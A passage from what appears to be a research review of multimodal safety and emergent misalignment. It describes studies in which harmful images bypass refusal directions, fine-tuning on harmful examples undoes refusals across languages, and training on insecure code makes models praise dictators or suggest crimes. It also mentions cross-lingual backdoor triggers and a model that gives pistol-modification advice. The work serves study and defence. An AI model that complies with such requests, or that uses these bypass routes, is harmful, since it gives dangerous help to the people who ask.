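Training never compared audio with text. But if the model represents a recording of barking close to pictures of dogs, and the word "dog" close to those pictures too, the recording and the word will also be close to each other. The model can then classify a sound by finding the closest written label. On a test with 50 kinds of sound, it was right 66.9% of the time, compared with 2.75% for a random baseline. AudioCLIP, an earlier model trained directly on audio with text labels, scored 68.6%. The gap was wider on a harder test with 527 kinds of sound (17.6,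 against 28.4 for AudioCLIP), though AudioCLIP's training had included that test's labels.

Images connect the other types of data in ImageBind as English connects languages in translation, a parallel that Girdhar and colleagues draw. Two types of data that were never paired in training are connected by two links, one from each to images. ImageBind has an easier task than a translation system, however, because it only measures similarity and doesn't have to produce output in the correct language. To produce pictures from sounds, the researchers had to pass its audio representations to a separate image generator.

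Later systems used other hubs. *Continual Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes LanguageBind, which matches every modality to text, and UniBind, which matches modalities to reference points computed from descriptions generated by language models.

### Attaching an encoder to a language model

Current chat models use a language model to process every kind of input. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) describes the usual design. An encoder processes the image, and a small network called a projector converts the encoder's output into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image together with the written prompt. Audio models use a similar design.

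The language model can already follow instructions and answer questions, so the new parts mainly have to convert images into a form it can use. They can learn much of this from ordinary captioned images. Safety training, however, requires harmful images paired with requests and suitable answers. According to D'Incà and colleagues, such data is much harder to collect than harmful text, so most of these models inherit their safety from the language model and get little safety training of their own.

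According to *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), the first fine-tuning dataset for the safety of image-and-text models was VLGuard, from 2024. Existing safety data still mostly covers single modalities and pairs such as text with an image, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists the lack of more complex combinations as a limitation. Some developers add safety work for a new modality. OpenAI, for example, did extra work on GPT-4o's audio abilities because they brought new risks, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*.

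### The same request with a picture

In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much less often models refuse harmful requests when images are included. They took 972 harmful requests from an existing test, each in a text-only version and a version that combined text with an image. The table shows how often six models refused.

| Model | Text alone | Text and image | Drop in percentage points |
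|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 |

For the first four models, which are openly available, the paper gives an average drop of "31.61%", meaning percentage points. Their average refusal rate fell from 57.5% to 25.9%, so they refused about 55% less often.

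A model might refuse less often because it doesn't understand the picture. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash whether the two versions of each harmful request had the same intent. GPT-5.4-mini answered yes for 97% of the requests and Gemini-3-Flash for 98%. They also had GPT-5.4-mini review the open models' answers to image requests that those models had not refused. Between 83% and 98% of these answers addressed the harmful intent at least partly, and 1% to 16% were off topic.

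Misunderstanding therefore seems to explain only a small part of the drop. The second check matters more because it concerns the tested models' own answers, but it probably covered only a sample, since the published percentages don't fit the full number of unrefused requests. For LLaVA-NeXT, most of the answers only partly addressed the intent of the request. An answer can also be on topic even if the model failed to detect that the request was harmful.

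### A refusal signal that images fail to reach

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues computed a refusal direction from text alone by comparing harmful requests that a model refused with harmless ones. They then gave the model harmless requests with images and pushed its activity along this direction until it refused. They estimated the refusal boundary as the median push needed for 20 such requests.

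A push of this size along the direction learned from text made the four open models refuse 68% to 92% of 50 harmless image requests. They refused at most 8% after an equal push in the opposite direction, and at most 18% after one at right angles. So this direction also controls refusal when the input includes an image.

Harmful image requests often did not cross the boundary. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of harmful text requests crossed it, compared with 42.6% of harmful image requests. In Llama the shares were 89.0% and 51.9%, and in the two LLaVA models almost no harmful image requests crossed it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact and that harmful images bypass it. Their evidence is stronger for a shared direction than for a shared boundary, because they had to estimate separate boundaries for text and images. When they trained the models to move harmful image requests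 past the boundary, the average refusal rate rose to 99%, while scores on ordinary tasks fell by less than 2%.

That repair needed harmful images. D'Incà and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction from text could improve safety without them. They computed the direction from harmful and harmless written instructions, then strengthened it while models described harmful and harmless pictures. In most layers, this made the models refuse to describe more of the harmful pictures than of the harmless ones.

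The result depended heavily on the layer. At layer 10 of Gemma 3, refusals had little to do with harm, and the model refused 96.4% of harmless pictures. A stronger push also led to more refusals of harmless pictures and eventually to worse performance on ordinary tasks.

A third difficulty was that pictures in general moved the activity towards refusal, whatever they showed. To correct for this, the researchers fed the models randomly coloured images with no content, and subtracted the average activity these produced. Their full method, MARS, changes the activity h in one chosen layer as follows:

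new activity = h + r × v if (h − n) · v > 0, and h otherwise

Here n is the average for the coloured images and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The size of the push, r, is the distance from the corrected activity to the nearer of two averages, one for written requests the model accepted and one for those it refused. The table shows refusal rates before and after. The videos were harmful but came with harmless-sounding prompts.

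| Model | Harmful images | Harmless images | Harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | Not reported |

On video, Qwen3-VL gained 59.4 percentage points from a direction computed without using any videos. InternVL gained only about seven, so a large gain on images does not guarantee one on video. The video test also included no harmless videos, so it could not show how many of those the adjusted models would refuse. Scores on ordinary questions about images barely changed for four of the models, but Qwen3.5 fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on one test, a larger drop than D'Incà and colleagues' phrase "modest over-refusal"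 suggests.

Zhang and colleagues found that harmful images were too close to the harmless side, while D'Incà and colleagues found that even harmless images were pulled towards refusal. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true if adding any image shifts the model's activity by a similar amount without causing a refusal. The separate boundary for images allows for such a shift, and MARS subtracts it. In both studies, harmful and harmless images differed only slightly along the text direction. A model can therefore use the same refusal signal for text and images but fail to trigger it when the harmful content is in the image, as also happens with harmful requests in some low-resource languages.

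### Speech keeps the words

Refusals carry over better to speech. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, gave speech models the same harmful requests in writing and aloud, and found little drop in refusals when the requests were spoken. Gemini-3-Pro refused requests more often when they were in clear speech (92.1%) than in English text (82.5%). *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) also found only small differences in toxicity between answers to spoken and written prompts. Phi4's answers were more toxic after spoken prompts, and Qwen2's were more toxic after written ones.

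One likely reason is that a spoken request contains the same words as a written one. Foo and Lee (2026) studied five models in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* and found that refusal of spoken requests depended mainly on the middle and later layers of the inherited language model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, interfering with a direction computed from text had 99% of the effect of interfering with one computed from speech. All the recordings were artificial voices reading written prompts, so the model may have been working from something like an internal transcript.

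Text can even be a better source than speech for such a direction. According to *SARSteer* (2025), harmful and harmless speech differ inside audio models in ways that make a direction computed from speech unreliable, so its method uses written refusals instead.

Other safeguards carried over less well. Gemini-3-Pro disclosed sensitive details such as account numbers in 23.9% of written tests and 77.7% of tests in clear speech.

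The largest failures came when the words were harmless and only the sound revealed a risk, such as when a child asked how to use a power drill. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult, it was right 90.0% of the time. But when it answered the children's requests, it took the speaker's age into account in only 0.5% of cases, even though it was told that the voice might matter. Gemini-3-Pro could also usually recognize a child's voice, but it took age into account in 39.5% of cases. This rose to 85.0% when the written prompt identified the speaker as a child.

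### Harm that appears only in combination

A picture can change the meaning of a harmless question in the same way. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies requests whose harm appears only when the text and image are read together. Sometimes the image is dangerous and the text is not. In other cases both are harmless on their own, as when someone requests a slogan for a challenge to "eat all of them in 24 hours" and attaches a photo of an enormous number of burgers.

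In a pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the harm was stated in the text, but only 53.3% were safe when it was in the image. In another test, Qwen3-VL 8B failed to refuse 33% of prompts that paired harmful text with a harmless image, and 92% of prompts that paired harmless text with a harmful image. The second test counted refusals by matching set phrases, so it may have missed suitable warnings worded differently.

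Xiao and colleagues then read 200 of Qwen3-VL's failures. In 37%, the model seemed to overlook the danger in the image. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous content without treating it as a safety concern. For instance, when asked for tips on swapping the parts of "this mechanical item", it correctly identified the item as a pistol and then gave advice.

The layers most involved in refusal also gave little attention to harmful parts of the image. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention given to text, while harmful parts of images received 2.98% of the attention given to images. These shares are hard to compare, because an image usually takes up far more tokens than a short question, and the harmful part may be a small fraction of them.

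The researchers also tested whether the signal from harmful text could help a model refuse combined requests. They took the model's average activity on harmful texts it had refused, subtracted its average activity on combined requests it had failed to refuse, and added the difference to its activity on combined requests. This made refusals more likely. In some layers just before those that produce refusals, the effect was much larger for harmful combinations than for harmless questions about images.

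They refined one such direction with 300 harmful and 217 harmless examples, without changing the model's weights. On a test where the text and the image are each harmless on their own, Qwen3-VL's unsafe answers fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. Answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model was not just refusing everything. About one answer in five was still unsafe, even with a direction trained on combinations of text and images.

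## Does harmful training spread beyond its own language and task?

The effects of harmful training often spread well beyond its own language and task. Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers in one language can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests in many others, and fine-tuning on bad answers to one kind of request can lead to harmful answers to unrelated ones. Some of this damage seems to spread through the same shared representations as useful transfer, but they are probably not the only cause.

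### From one language to others

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of two chat models, each on a small set of harmful examples in a single language, then tested each copy in nine languages. The table shows how often Qwen2 7B gave harmful answers before and after fine-tuning in English alone.

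| Test language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 1.0% to 58.4% in Italian, from 0.3% to 55.2% in Arabic and from 9.5% to 57.4% in Bengali. Damage also spread from other languages to English. After fine-tuning in Chinese, Qwen2 gave harmful answers more often in English than in Chinese.

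The damage spread more evenly across languages than refusal training did in the 70B model of the RefusEU experiment, where training on English examples protected the model much less in Slovenian than in English. One likely reason is that a refusal depends on several steps, and fine-tuning can break one that many languages share.

Poppi and colleagues found some evidence that harmful answers in different languages depend on many of the same weights. For each language, they identified the 20% of weights whose changes mattered most for harmful answers. In the Qwen2 copy fine-tuned in English, the English set shared 90.5% of its weights with the Italian set and 61.5% with the Arabic one, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The overlap with a set for harmless English instructions was 36.2%. But when the researchers kept the shared weights fixed, fine-tuning did similar damage by changing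 other weights.

The damage sometimes extended beyond refusals. Poppi and colleagues report that the models kept their general abilities, but after English fine-tuning, Qwen2's score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 50.5% to 42.0% in Bengali and rose slightly in English.

Poppi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Xuanli He and colleagues in which hidden triggers for harmful behaviour carried over between languages.

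Harmless fine-tuning data can also affect safety, but much less predictably. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in one of nine languages, then tested them with 440 harmful requests. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. But copies of Gemma 3 4B fine-tuned in languages other than English generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English, so a developer who tested only in English could have missed the problem. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, complied less often in almost every language, possibly because fine-tuning made its answers worse overall.

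### From insecure code to unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that harmful training can also spread between tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. "Emergent" here refers to behaviour that goes beyond the training examples, not to abilities that appear only in large models.

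*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. The second figure better indicates how common the behaviour was, because the researchers had chosen the 48 questions in advance. In this kind of test, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether it is safe and well-meaning) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes garbled text.

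The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests to say that the code was for a security course. Training on this version largely eliminated the broad misalignment, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. This contrast may not hold for every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 14B, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training with the original requests, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training with the security-course requests.

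Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, also produced it. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested options such as robbing a bank. Training on correct advice or secure code did not produce the effect.

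Emergent misalignment is more than a loss of refusals. Wang and colleagues found about as much of it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had refusal training as in one that had. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested a misaligned model on openly harmful requests and found little change in its responses. The model mainly erred by giving harmful answers to harmless questions.

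### Subject areas and tasks

Earlier tests of emergent misalignment mostly used either a mixture of questions or requests for advice on different subjects. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the subject and the task separately. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarising) to make 12 pairings. For each pairing, they fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3 7B on 4,100 harmful answers, then tested each copy on all 12 pairings.

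In all three models, misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject also tended to tutor badly in the others. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because the model can tell the user what to do in both. The table shows the average share of misaligned answers over all 12 test pairings.

| Task in training | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo-3 7B |
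|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 69.4% | 62.7% |
| Advice | 59.6% | 52.3% |
| Critique | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Summarising | 22.7% | 24.2% |

The subject of the training data made little difference. In OLMo-3, the average was 46.1% after training on medicine, 45.5% after sport and 47.9% after finance.

The low figures for summarising may partly reflect milder training data. Askin and colleagues used a looser definition of harm when they selected the summaries, because the usual one missed summaries that left out important warnings. Models also gave more misaligned answers to test questions that left more room for an answer that was harmful but still made sense.

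To control how similar the subjects and tasks were, the researchers also trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences. Each "subject" was a source of sequences, and each "task" was a rule for picking items from a sequence, such as the first or last one. Every rule had two valid answers, and the researchers labelled one of them misaligned. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model to give the misaligned answer for one task in one subject. The rate of misaligned answers then rose by 84 to 93 percentage points for the same task in all five subjects, including one that had almost nothing in common with the first. For the other five tasks, the increase ranged from about zero to 78 points and was largest when the rule was similar to the trained one.

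Misalignment spread further across subjects on tasks that the small model had learned well. Askin and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same computation for such a task in every subject, so changing it in one subject changes it in all of them. This shared computation would also let a skill learned in one subject work in another. The explanation doesn't require the model to have a malicious character, since nothing in the sequences is harmful.

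### Repairing the damage

Repair depended much less on the task. When Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned models on good answers from a single pairing, the rate of misaligned answers on a test covering 29 topics usually fell close to zero. Almost any pairing worked, whichever one had caused the damage. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 harmless examples to repair a model trained on insecure code.

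Quick repairs can be misleading, however. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B alternately on good and bad financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, which then stayed aligned even after more bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

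Removing harmful answers from training data may not prevent misalignment if a misaligned model wrote the remaining answers. Askin and colleagues had misaligned copies of Llama answer ordinary questions, filtered out the bad answers and trained fresh copies on what remained. The fresh copies still gave misaligned answers 29.8% of the time on average, compared with 52.1% for the models that had written the data. Here too, the misalignment depended more on the original model's training task than on the subject of that training.

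### A shared character trait

Nadaf describes two kinds of explanation for emergent misalignment. The first is that the model treats the training examples as evidence about their author. It learned in pretraining to imitate many kinds of writer, and training on harmful answers shifts it towards imitating a malicious one, which affects its answers on every topic. The second is that the spread is a side effect, because some of the weights that change to fit the narrow task also influence unrelated behaviour. The teaching control in the original experiment favours the first explanation, because the code was the same and only the apparent intent differed.

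Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for such a character inside GPT-4o. They compared the model's activity on 44 questions likely to reveal misalignment, before and after harmful fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then strengthened each of these in the original model and kept the ten that most affected misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

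The researchers also misaligned o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding wrong answers without showing it any examples. A reward contains far less information than a written answer, so they suggest the training may draw on a character the model could already represent. The model sometimes referred to a persona such as a "bad boy" in its written reasoning.

Nadaf tested more directly whether the character exists before fine-tuning. He ran the original Qwen2.5 14B on the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The difference in the model's activity gave a set of four directions for each of four subjects, including code and sport. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sets overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random sets.

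Removing the shared directions from the model's activity throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The removal result is harder to interpret because removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the misalignment may have been absent partly because the training had failed.

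### Directions from early pretraining

If fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model can already represent, the model must have learned that representation in earlier training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for its origin in 17 versions of OLMo-3 7B saved at different points in pretraining. The study covered four traits: evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right), impoliteness and humour.

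An unfinished model cannot follow instructions the way a chat assistant can, so the researchers had it continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who wanted to cause harm in some and was harmless in others. They kept only continuations that made sense and fitted the description, then computed a direction for evil from the difference in the model's average activity between the two sets. They found the other three directions the same way.

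Usable directions for the traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed even earlier, since the method for finding them works only once a model can write coherent text. The traits developed at different rates, and humour had barely emerged by the end. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, but adding the early directions to the finished chat model's activations still made it express the traits more strongly, so later training had refined the directions without replacing them.

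The result for evil, the trait most relevant to emergent misalignment, was weaker in a second model, Apertus 8B. Directions for evil taken from the model before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished chat model, although early directions for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked. Even in OLMo-3, the experiment shows that the directions can influence the finished model, but it does not show that harmful fine-tuning works by strengthening them.

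### One cause or several?

Misalignment may not come from a single malicious character. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice. The researchers tested about 30 suspicious features per model, and a fifth of them could cause misalignment on their own. In Gemma 2 9B, three features that did so produced different kinds of answer to the same question. One answer was megalomaniacal, one was about strict gender morality and one called for mass mobilisation. Some of the features that were best at causing misalignment could not be used to remove it from fine-tuned models, so those models may have become misaligned in another way.

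Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The question-and-answer format or the style of model-written text must therefore have contributed along with the harmful content.

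The evidence for other proposed internal signs of misalignment is mixed. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that separately misaligned models have three important attention heads in the same places, and that activity from one model's heads can partly replace another's. Earlier work described a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes as a model becomes misaligned, but Rao and colleagues found that such turns did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

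The effect also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report average harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 out of 100 after harmful fine-tuning, depending on the question. These scores correlated weakly (about 0.3 on average) with the same model's scores before any chat training. The model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning also partly predicted them. But different training data produced different patterns of harm in the same model, so neither the model nor the data alone determines the result.

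Zhang and colleagues consider another possible cause, that further training partly overwrites earlier safety training. They fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some. Forgetting safety training could explain why good answers had this effect, which a shift towards a malicious character would not easily explain. But forgetting cannot explain everything, since GPT-4o became misaligned even when it had no refusal training to forget.

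## How well can transfer be predicted before deployment?

Developers can predict fairly well how a model will do on simple tasks in a new language. In a detailed test on school maths, forecasts of a language's average difficulty for models were off by about 3 percentage points, and forecasts of a single model's score were off by about 6. There is little evidence that developers can predict whether a model will refuse harmful requests in a new language, because researchers have hardly tested such forecasts.

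Theory is little help so far. The upper bound on error that Zhao and colleagues proved grows with the number of links between two languages, but it does not give the actual error. Forecasts therefore rely on patterns in test results.

### School maths in 15 languages

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 openly available models, 11 of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The questions came from 100 templates for school word problems, in which software can change the names and numbers. Native speakers reviewed every translation and adapted details such as currencies. Each template had 20 versions, which gave 2,000 matching questions in each of the 15 languages, so differences in a model's scores between languages reflect the language and not the difficulty of the maths.

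The researchers then fitted a regression, an equation that estimates how much each factor contributes to the result:

log [p / (1 − p)] = 1.77 × size + 0.77 × resources + 0.67 × reasoning − 0.25 × distance + adjustments

Here p is the chance that a model solves a problem. "Resources" is the number of web pages in the language in Common Crawl, and "distance" is how much the language's grammar differs from that of English. "Reasoning" is 1 if the model reasons step by step and 0 otherwise. The adjustments allow for the particular model, language and problem, and for factors that affect one another. One unit of size is 3.6 times as many weights, and one unit of resources is 7.3 times as many web pages. If p starts at 50%, one more unit of size alone raises it to 85%, one more unit of resources alone raises it to 68%, and one more unit of distance alone lowers it to 44%. Enevoldsen and colleagues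 estimate that a model with 32 billion weights does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English.

Larger models and models that reasoned had smaller gaps between high-resource and low-resource languages. Some of this narrowing is an artifact of the scoring, because a model that already scores close to 100% in English can improve only in other languages. Excluding models that scored 90% or more in English reduced the effect of size on the gap by about 30%. Size did not narrow the gap for languages with very different grammar, and there was only weak evidence that reasoning did.

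Resources and the other language features explain 92% of the variation in how difficult languages are for models in general, but only 23% of the variation specific to a model and a language, such as one model being unusually bad at Estonian. In a version of the regression that let each problem's difficulty vary by language, the figures were 91% and 16%. The unexplained variation is large enough that a model with an expected score of 50% could easily score 36% or 64%.

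With only 15 languages, a regression can fit the data well and still predict badly. Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore removed one language at a time, fitted the regression to the other 14 and predicted the scores in the missing one. They also tried adding results from a few templates in the missing language. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Templates from the new language | Error for one model's score | Error for the language's average |
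|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.98 | 3.17 |
| 1 | 8.38 | 6.66 |
| 2 | 7.02 | 4.35 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 3.29 |
| 10 | 4.19 | 2.38 |
| 20 | 2.73 | 1.44 |

Without any templates from the new language, the forecast of one model's score had 39% less error than assuming the model would match its average in the other languages. Adding ten templates, or 200 questions, reduced the error further. Adding only one or two made the forecast worse, probably because a single problem can be unusually easy or hard in a particular language.

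These forecasts use the model's own results in the other 14 languages, so a developer still has to test the model in those languages first. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.96, but this overstates how accurate the forecasts are. The models' average scores ranged from 5% to 95%, so forecasts could achieve a high correlation largely by separating very weak models from very strong ones, which is easy.

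A good forecast of the score can miss other weaknesses. Models scored 3.1 points lower on the new versions of the problems than on the original wording, which they may have seen in training. The drop ranged from 1.7 points in English to 5.5 in Russian, and neither resources nor grammatical distance predicted its size. The effect of resources also grew as models worked through a problem, from about 0.3 for picking out the right numbers to 0.4 for the intermediate steps and 0.7 for the final answer. A test of whether a model understands the question would therefore underestimate the gap.

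### When one forecast is badly wrong

The regression predicted that Apertus-70B would score 75% in English. It scored 23%, although it averaged 58.5% in the other 14 languages. English has the most web text of any language and a grammatical distance of zero, so the language features gave no reason to expect a low score. The answer format may have been the cause, because models had to put the final number inside a special marker and an answer without one counted as wrong. Across all models, the share of answers in the right format ranged from 94.5% in German to 77.1% in Marathi.

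Several large models also did much worse in Estonian than predicted. Olmo 3.1, with 32 billion weights, scored 96.4% in English and averaged 73.2% in the other languages, but scored only 19.3% in Estonian.

A miss like this mainly affects people who use that language when the ability is an ordinary one, but a miss in safety can affect everyone, because someone who wants help with a crime can try one language after another until the model answers. The weakest language therefore matters more than the average. In the RefusEU experiment, the 70B model gave harmful answers about four times as often in Slovenian as on average after English-only refusal training.

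The acceptable error also differs. A six-point error hardly changes the meaning of a maths score of 75%. But if a developer expects a model to answer 1% of harmful requests and it answers 7%, it is answering seven times as many as expected.

### Forecasts from linguistic features

Researchers can also predict how much training in one language will help in another. In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026) did this with 387 features from two databases of the world's languages, covering properties such as word order. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict measured transfer scores from these features. The scores came from an earlier project called ATLAS and covered 552 pairs of source and target languages, drawn from 24 languages.

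When the forest's training data left out all scores involving one of the two languages, its predictions had a correlation of 0.705 with the measured scores and could account for about half of their variation. When the data left out both languages, the correlation fell to about 0.41, and the predictions could account for about a sixth of the variation. The correlation probably fell because some languages are good sources for almost any target. The forest can learn how useful a language tends to be if its training data includes that language in other pairs.

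Even 0.705 is probably optimistic, because Harmsen and colleagues chose the forest's settings using the same 24 languages. When they chose the settings separately within each training set, the correlation fell to 0.58. A control that used only script, language family, region and the size of the language's Wikipedia reached 0.62. With so few languages, the researchers could not rule out that the grammatical features beat this control by chance. A single score for how similar two languages are predicted almost nothing on its own, with a correlation of 0.04.

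The title's "zero-compute" also applies only to new predictions, because the forest was trained on results from ATLAS, which took hundreds of training runs.

The linguistic similarities that best predict transfer depend on the task. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) compared transfer among 263 languages. Similar syntax best predicted transfer in labelling parts of speech and analysing sentence grammar. When a simple classifier sorted texts by topic by counting short letter sequences, the best predictor was how many three-letter sequences the languages shared.

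Transfer also depends on which languages the model was pretrained on, which grammar databases don't record. When Blaschke and colleagues gave the topic classifier internal representations from mBERT, an older multilingual model, its average accuracy was 68.3% if mBERT's pretraining had covered both the source and target languages, 46.5% if it had covered only the target, 36.1% if only the source, and 33.2% if neither.

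### Similarity inside the model

A language's grammar is the same for every model, but models differ in how well they have learned the language. Several researchers have therefore tried to predict transfer from how similarly a particular model represents two languages.

*Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense, 2025) used this idea to choose training data for a new language. For each piece of a word in that language, the method finds five neighbours, which are the pieces from other languages with the most similar activity inside the model. The neighbours of French "probablement" included Italian "probabilmente" and English "likely". The dataset that supplies the most neighbours ranks first.

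LangRank, an earlier system, uses vocabulary overlap and linguistic features. For labelling parts of speech with mBERT, in the setting with the most languages, it scored 9.0 and the new method scored 44.5 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 100 and gives most weight to the top places. Models trained on the new method's top five choices averaged 73.4% accuracy, compared with 58.7% for LangRank's. The new method worked less well for languages that the model represented poorly, which are often the ones where a developer most needs a forecast.

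Internal similarity did not win everywhere. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, ran 816 training experiments with 12 African languages and three models built for such languages. One of their measures of similarity was:

gap = average similarity of translated sentence pairs − average similarity of all sentence pairs

Subtracting the second average matters because some models represent even unrelated sentences similarly. The table shows the strength of the rank correlation with transfer for this measure and for distance on the family tree of languages.

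| Task | Predictor | AfriBERTa | AfroXLM-R | Serengeti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | Internal similarity | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Finding names | Family-tree distance | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Labelling parts of speech | Internal similarity | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Labelling parts of speech | Family-tree distance | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Internal similarity predicted transfer better than family-tree distance did for AfriBERTa and, by a smaller margin, for Serengeti, but worse for AfroXLM-R. On a third task, judging the sentiment of tweets, internal similarity was a weak predictor, though the test covered only 30 language pairs.

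When AfriBERTa was used to find names, the language with the highest internal similarity was the best source half the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. For the other two models, it was the best source 25% and 33% of the time.

Similarity scores also aren't comparable between models. When Idris and colleagues pooled the results for finding names from all three models, the correlation became slightly negative, at −0.18. AfriBERTa had the largest gaps between translated and other sentences but the lowest scores on the task. A developer therefore can't use a level of similarity that meant good transfer in one model as a safe threshold for another.

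These were older types of model, fine-tuned for each task. Users of current language models more often put a few examples in the prompt. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six small language models four examples in one language and a question in another, using 18 languages and seven tasks. Linguistic similarity mostly failed to predict the scores. Internal similarity predicted them much better, though the size of the improvement depended on the task and model.

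This may be partly because internal similarity reflects which languages are easy for the model, not which pairs work well together. The models did far better in English than in Telugu or Bengali, whatever language the examples were in. If a model represents its strongest languages most similarly to one another, similarity will correlate with high scores even if the language of the examples makes no difference.

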